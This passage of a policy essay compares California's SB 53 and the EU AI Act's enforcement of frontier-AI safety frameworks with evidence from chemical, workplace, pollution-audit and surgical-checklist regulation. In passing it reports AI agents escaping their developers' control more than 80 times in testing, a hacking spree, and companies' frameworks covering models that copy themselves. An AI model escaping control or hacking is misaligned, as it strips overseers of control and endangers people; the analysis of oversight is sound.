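The accusation of misleading the public resembles the FTC's privacy cases, in which the agency holds companies to promises they made voluntarily. So a state may not need an AI law to give safety promises some legal force. But general consumer law is slower and less predictable, because a judge has to decide whether a statement such as "we monitor our models closely" was misleading. Under SB 53, the state can instead ask whether the company followed its framework.

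The state says OpenAI also admitted to the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had voluntarily told the public about the worst case, but it disclosed the full number only after the office asked. That number may combine trivial escapes with serious ones.

California could not get the details just by asking. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of obstruction, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, the "verify" part of California's approach works poorly against a company that resists, even when the state uses subpoenas.

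### The EU's version

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

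A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. It is voluntary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies may comply with the Act in another way. Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a framework that meets the code's criteria and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. They must also give the Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains.

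The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026, when the Act's labelling duties also began. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whereas California's Attorney General has had to complain in court about answers that lacked detail.

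The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that the Office also asked companies with systemic-risk models about their extra duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before the Office, and found it very cooperative until the powers took effect. Companies had legal duties for a year with no prospect of a fine, so it should be possible to see what enforcement adds.

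The Office may not have enough staff to police frontier models. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but they cover all its work, including funding research and promoting AI in industry. Those who police frontier models have to read long technical reports from companies with thousands of employees and judge whether any necessary tests are missing.

| | Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme | California | EU, for companies that sign the code |
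|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content of the company's rules | Whatever the regulator insists on | A list of topics | Detailed criteria |
| Approval before the rules apply | Yes | No | No |
| Who sees the rules | The regulator | The public, except for redactions | The AI Office |
| Outside checks | Officials supervise the company's inspectors | No compulsory audit | The AI Office can test models, and the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
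| Maximum fine | Not fixed | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law is better for outside critics such as the Midas Project, which needed public documents to make its comparison, while the EU's is better for an authority that wants to check whether the documents are true. A single law could easily serve both purposes.

### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

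The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were supposed to take effect on the same day as the AI Office's new powers, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. One of the main reasons was that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance weren't ready.

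This is some evidence that enforced self-regulation is quicker. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models in less than a year, with comments from companies and others, and the duties it covers started on time. The standards bodies had more time but missed their deadline.

However, the comparison makes the code look better than it is. The standards are supposed to define what counts as adequate accuracy, for example, for a whole class of products. The code leaves many of the equivalent decisions to each company, so companies still have to do part of the work that delayed the standards, and it is harder to see whether they have done it.

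Because of the delay, a company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no advantage over a competitor that waited, and both may expect the next deadline to slip too.

### Before and after the laws

Most frontier companies had safety frameworks before any law could penalise them for not having one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, over half of them that year. Many had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those promises can't be credited to the laws, though some companies may have kept them sooner because they expected the laws.

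There is better evidence that the laws changed what the frameworks contain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several companies updated their frameworks in 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals and models that copy themselves. The EU's code, published in mid-2025, lists manipulation and loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. The other two are cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

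OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers exactly these four categories. Its voluntary policy was narrower because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the Midas Project says that policy doesn't assess loss of control either. The code is the obvious explanation for the two additional categories because the lists match. So the law probably changed OpenAI's document, but if the Midas Project is right, the company kept evaluating its models under the old policy. That would be the symbolic compliance that sceptics predict, though it could also mean that OpenAI was slow to put a new framework into practice.

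There is much less evidence about conduct. In early 2026, companies' frameworks still differed in their definitions of risk tiers, their testing intervals and the responses to danger they promised. Some companies would only pause development, for example, while others mentioned deleting a model's weights. These differences make it hard to say whether the average company became more careful. The July breakouts came half a year after SB 53 took effect, so having a legally binding framework didn't ensure that a company could contain its models. The law may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many breakouts there would have been without it.

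Researchers could learn more by checking each promise in the January 2026 frameworks against the documents the same company published with its later models. The Midas Project did this for one company and one promise. Doing it for every company would show how often companies follow their own rules, at least where the evidence is public. To estimate the effect of legal force, researchers would need to do the same for promises from 2024, when breaking one had no legal consequences.

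### Will companies write rules they can easily keep?

A company that can be penalised for breaking its own safety rules has a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its commitment to pause, as a separate voluntary document. Because the commitment was already outside the legal framework, Anthropic's decision to drop it in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, is weak evidence that the threat of penalties led the company to promise less. OpenAI also has one policy for complying with the law and another that it calls the foundation of its work.

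A company with both a legal and a voluntary safety document can limit its legal exposure by making only modest promises in the legal one, where breaking them is a violation, and keeping ambitious promises in the voluntary one. SB 53 also lets a company change its legal framework, even to weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This temptation grows with the size of the penalty. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion thinks there is a 10% chance that it would break a demanding promise and get caught. Under California's law, making the promise adds at most $100,000 to the company's expected fines, which gives it little reason to soften the wording. If an equivalent failure could bring the EU's maximum fine, the promise adds up to €30 million, and the company's lawyers will want to soften it. Heavy fines therefore make companies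 more likely to keep their promises, but less willing to make demanding ones.

A law with heavy fines needs minimum standards for what the company promises. The EU has some, because the code's criteria apply to every signatory, and a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in another way. Ayres and Braithwaite dealt with the same problem by letting the regulator reject weak rules. That would be harder for frontier AI than for most industries, because officials would have to recognise a strong rule, and the scheme assumes that companies know more than officials. Officials could still compare companies. If four promise to let outsiders test a model before release, the fifth should have to explain why it can't.

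Published frameworks let the public make the same comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Disclosure rose after the first transparency index, which suggests that public assessment can work, but it later fell, so the effect may not last.

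The OpenAI dispute doesn't fit especially well with the objection that companies write themselves easy rules. OpenAI made a specific, checkable promise to assign a model one of three tiers in four categories and publish the result, which is fairly easy for a company that already runs extensive tests. If it broke that promise, the problem was that it released three models without publishing the tiers, not that the rule was too easy. A non-profit publicly accused it of the breach.

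## What enforcement achieved in medicine, factories and chemicals

AI laws are too new for researchers to tell whether enforcement prevents harm. Older industries have longer records and better experiments. California has randomly selected some workplaces for safety inspections, and an Indian state has randomly assigned auditors to factories. No government has run similar experiments with AI companies. Researchers in these older fields can also count injuries, deaths and pounds of toxic chemicals, while AI researchers often have only published documents to study.

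### A chemical industry code without penalties

The closest precedent for the AI companies' pledges is Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry adopted in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt the code, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. For example, companies had to reduce their waste continually, but the code didn't say by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described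 the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox could test the code because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect given its size and branch of the industry.

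Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore do not conclude that the code made members worse, though they found no sign that it helped.

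King and Lenox also compared members and non-members before and after the code began, a comparison that would best test the White House commitments. After 1989, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, and the rate for members rose by about 2. For plants instead of companies, the figures were 13 and 6. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts since joining, even if the code had contributed nothing to them.

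The code may still have done some good. King and Lenox suggest that it could have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, in which case the non-members' progress was partly due to the code. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study didn't measure worker accidents or emergency planning, which the code also covered.

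A regulator backed the self-regulation of American nuclear operators, the earlier example of success. King and Lenox note that the operators' association twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later moved towards outside oversight. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need both an outside threat and impartial checks.

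The White House commitments of 2023 shared the code's main weaknesses, since they had no penalties and few measurable targets. But King and Lenox could evaluate the code only because a binding law required companies to disclose their emissions. No law makes AI companies report harm every year in a standard form, so nobody could repeat the study on them. Even with emissions data, King and Lenox had to choose how to weigh one chemical against another, and their weights correlated only weakly or moderately with two alternative scales. Weighing a biased hiring tool against a chatbot that gives dangerous advice would be much harder.

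### Inspections chosen at random

It is hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can therefore give highly inaccurate results.

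California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency hadn't chosen, using data from 1996 to 2006. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The plausible ranges for these reductions, converted from the published logarithmic scale, are 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

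In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The inspections didn't seem to harm the companies. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

Levine told Congress that the researchers had analysed the inspections like a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated the evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they built a comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and size. Some of those companies might have been on the list but never inspected. But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so this is still much better evidence than anyone has on AI inspections.

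The researchers took their injury figures from workers' insurance claims because inspectors often tell companies to keep fuller injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency fined a few very large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at factories of that size then more than doubled. AI regulators are likely to face the same problem with incident reports, and researchers have no equivalent of insurance claims to check them against.

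Levine also explained why the good record of a voluntary safety programme can mislead. The federal Voluntary Protection Programs admit only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 average workplaces adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. After two years, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have low injury rates and a record of improvement. An AI pledge open only to companies that already meet its standards would look successful for the same reason.

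The California result is evidence that inspections can change what happens to people as well as what companies write down. It applies best to AI products that many organisations use. For example, New York City could pick several hundred employers at random, inspect their hiring software, and later compare how they and other employers treat matched applications. Frontier AI has too few companies for such a trial, and the accidents that matter most are too rare to compare between groups.

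AI products also change faster than factories. A guard fitted to a saw will probably still be there in five years, but a company may replace its model within months, and the new one may not include the fix. Inspectors would have to return more often or check how the company tests each new version.

The benefit also depends on the inspectors. The California State Auditor has since criticised Cal/OSHA for incomplete case files and slow responses. In two cases, the agency took more than a month to begin inspections that the law required it to start within three working days.

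### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments often leave checking compliance to private auditors, as New York City does with hiring software. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this for industrial pollution since 1996. Auditors measured a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sent a yearly report to the state regulator. But the plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

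Gujarat already had rules against this kind of conflict. An audit team could carry out no more than 15 audits a year, and the state could in principle strike off inaccurate auditors, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies. Officials still suspected that many reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Of 473 plants, they randomly placed 233 in a reformed system with four features:

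- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. The plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest improvement. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) adds that 20% of audits in the reformed system were chosen for rechecking, and that the state used the reports to enforce its pollution laws.

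Rechecking a fraction of audits can expose an auditor who routinely falsifies reports. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies one report will probably get away with it, but one who falsifies all 15 in a year has a 96% chance that at least one will be rechecked.

Because the researchers introduced the first three features together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Rechecks may have been enough to keep auditors honest without random assignment, or they may have worked only because auditors no longer depended on the plants for business. The trial also can't show that honest audits would have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

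Current practice in AI closely resembles Gujarat's old system. New York employers choose the auditors who test their hiring software, and the six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire their own auditors by the end of December. An AI authority could instead collect a fee from each company, assign the auditors itself and have someone else repeat part of the auditors' work.

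Repeating the work should be easier for AI in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model and the test data, whereas smoke has gone by the time a second inspector arrives. But two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may ask different questions and reach different conclusions, while two competent teams using the same smokestack equipment are measuring the same pollutant. There are also few qualified evaluators of frontier AI, and if only three firms can do the work, assigning one at random won't stop them from wanting to please future clients.

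### The surgical checklist

Supporters of AI checklists often point to surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compares results at eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. Staff using it stop at set points in an operation to confirm basics such as the patient's identity. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks of publication.

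To push hospitals to use surgical safety checklists, the Canadian province of Ontario required them from July 2010 to report how often they did so, and it published the figures. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the fall in deaths was small enough to be due to chance.

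| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% | −47% |
| Ontario, all operations | 0.71% | 0.65% | −8% |
| Ontario, patients admitted to hospital | 1.71% | 1.58% | −8% |
| Ontario, emergency operations | 4.51% | 4.12% | −9% |

Patients admitted to hospital in Ontario died slightly more often at the start than those in the 2009 study, yet their death rate fell by only 8% (third row). Most of Ontario's operations were minor, same-day ones, which might have left little room for improvement, but this can't be the main explanation for the small overall change.

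A more likely explanation is that many Ontario hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. After June 2010, hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, but staff there fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths at that hospital fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. This doesn't prove that completing it saved them, because staff may skip items in a crisis, when patients are already more likely to die.

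The 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Staff knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful, and the study had no comparison group. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies with similarly large effects combined the checklist with team training or used a much longer set of checklists. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited for the deadline, which is mild evidence against the idea that results depend on enthusiasm.

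The Ontario results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't show that the checklist failed. If the observed fall was real and the checklist caused it, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months that the researchers examined, which would be a large benefit from such a simple measure. But the data rule out a reduction close to the one in 2009.

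Ontario's experience suggests that AI laws requiring companies to report that they carried out a review may achieve little. A company could truthfully report reviewing 98% of its releases for bias without its products becoming fairer. Checklists may be even less effective in AI than in surgery, because a surgical team can confirm in seconds that it has the right patient, while "consider who might be harmed" has no obvious point at which the work is finished. Ontario also had death records that showed the policy was achieving little. An AI regulator that collected only completed checklists would see near-perfect compliance and might conclude that its policy was working.

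### When companies keep their promises

Voluntary promises and enforcement can also work together. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on a commitment to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

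Routine inspections and explicit threats can affect a company differently, which could explain why these two findings seem to conflict. Managers who expect regular inspections have a lasting reason to keep a promise, while those who make one to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. The finding about competitors fits the social dilemma described earlier.

Short and Toffel also found that plants with a poor compliance record, where the public most needed self-regulation to work, were significantly less likely to follow through. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. Regulators didn't assign plants to these conditions at random, so some of the differences may come from the kind of company that regulators threaten.

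Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause met one of these conditions, since the company made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. But no regulator was watching Anthropic or its competitors, and the company dropped the promise in 2026. The White House Accord, which followed a series of escapes by the signatories' own models, looks less promising on both counts. The companies that signed the EU's code of practice now face an authority that can inspect all of them, so Short and Toffel's results suggest that they are more likely to keep their commitments. However, clean air inspectors could compare promises with decades of emissions rules, while the AI Office is still working out what to look for.

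### Fines, inspections and combinations

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of measures against corporate crime: laws, punishments, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations had a more consistent effect. The review therefore favours an approach like Braithwaite's responsive regulation, in which officials begin with persuasion and move to tougher measures if a company doesn't cooperate.

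The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Braithwaite, who had good reason to welcome it, replied in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) that the review had found a surprising number of useful studies but that most of its tests had limits. 3ie, a non-profit that assesses research on public policy, has low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review but high confidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same four researchers. "Corporate crime" also covers offences as different as price-fixing and pollution, and Schell-Busey and colleagues ask future researchers to define it more consistently and to evaluate particular programmes.

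The size of a fine may still matter even if punishment has a weak effect on average. In the earlier deterrence example, a fine of 10 had no effect unless the authority caught more than one breach in five. If authorities did little inspection under many of the laws in these studies, those laws and penalties would seem ineffective, even if the same penalties would deter companies that expected to be caught.

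For AI, the review is a reason to pay as much attention to an authority's inspectors as to its maximum fine.
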